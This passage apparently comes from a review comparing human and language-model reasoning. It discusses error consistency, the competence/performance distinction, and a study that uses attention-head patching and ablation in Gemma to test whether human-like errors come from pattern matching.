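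Suppose two pupils both use long multiplication and each makes a careless slip on a random 10% of the problems. They will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the problems, which is the rate expected by chance, so their error consistency is zero even though they use the same algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency means two decision makers are not using the same strategy, which is true if the errors come from the strategy itself, but not if they are random slips.

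Several of the disagreements described earlier depended partly on the design of the test, such as how briefly people saw the images or whether a model had to answer yes or no.

Performance failures can also produce false agreement. A person who isn't paying attention and a model that can't follow the instructions may both fail a question, but their shared failure isn't evidence of how either would reason if they had understood the task.

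The distinction between competence and performance is easy to misuse, because researchers can blame almost any failure on performance. This can lead to the double standard that Guest and Martin criticise. A good performance explanation should predict what would make the disagreement disappear, so that researchers can test it. If people fail because of time pressure, they should do better with more time. If a model fails because of the answer format, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers should show an ability that was missing from its typed answers.

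### Looking for the cause inside the model

Studdiford and Lupyan tried to look beyond behaviour by changing a model's internals and checking whether its answers became less human-like. They wanted to know whether everyday reasoning relies on abstract models of the world or on pattern matching, in which the particular objects in a scene affect the answer even when they shouldn't.

They first compared the behaviour of 142 people and 46 language models on 433 questions about short scenes. In one scene, Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Chicago is still north, but people were wrong about a third of the time. They did slightly worse with a nearby object, such as a painting.

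| Decision maker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% |
| People | 71% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 61% |

Gemma 4 12B fitted people's responses best of all the models, although it was less accurate than people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 fitted less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning on the questions that people found hard, so the length of its reasoning matched human difficulty more closely than its answers matched human errors.

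Gemma's scores correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. Both are averages over many questions, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In a further set of scenes that differed only in an irrelevant object, the correlation across single items was 0.40.

In that further set, when coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the scene had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Random slips can't explain a difference that large. In a separate group, people who saw questions again after getting them wrong tended to repeat their errors and wrote justifications for them.

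To find the cause of the human-like answers, Studdiford and Lupyan examined Gemma's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. For each question, they wrote three versions with a change that alters the right answer, such as "north" to "south", and three with a change that doesn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They ran the model on the original question but replaced one head's activity with its activity on a changed version, then measured how much the model's answer shifted. A head is abstraction-sensitive if activity from the versions with a different right answer shifts the model's answer more, and content-sensitive if activity from the other versions does.

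The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy on new questions better than the activity of the abstraction-sensitive heads did. Studdiford and Lupyan then switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the model's correlation with people, whereas switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The pattern held when they combined the results of 15 models, and also in the set of scenes with irrelevant changes.

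Switching off content-sensitive heads gives much stronger evidence about the models than a correlation could, because it changes a suspected cause and shows the effect. But it also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off random heads did, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all the later ones. A stricter comparison would switch off random heads that are in the same layers and lower accuracy by the same amount.

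The experiment can't show the same thing about people, because only Gemma had parts switched off. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching, but they infer this from the similar errors that Gemma and people make, so the inference depends on the same third premise as any other shared-process claim. They do say that people can represent abstract models of the world, and point out that someone who makes one of these mistakes can step back and see it.

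The human errors also have other possible explanations. People cook stew on stoves but seldom heat coffee on them, so a reader who wonders why the story mentions the stove may conclude that Ali is heating the stew. This would be a sensible inference from a detailed mental model of kitchens, and the answer would still depend on the object, as it does with pattern matching.

Experiments on people could help to separate these explanations. If readers assume that the stove must be relevant, telling them that Ali turned it on to boil an egg should make most of them say that the stew gets colder. If they are responding to the pairing of stew and stove, the extra sentence should make much less difference. Running the same sentences through Gemma would show whether its answers change where people's do. Agreement there would be more informative than another correlation on the original scenes, because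 the two explanations predict different human responses.
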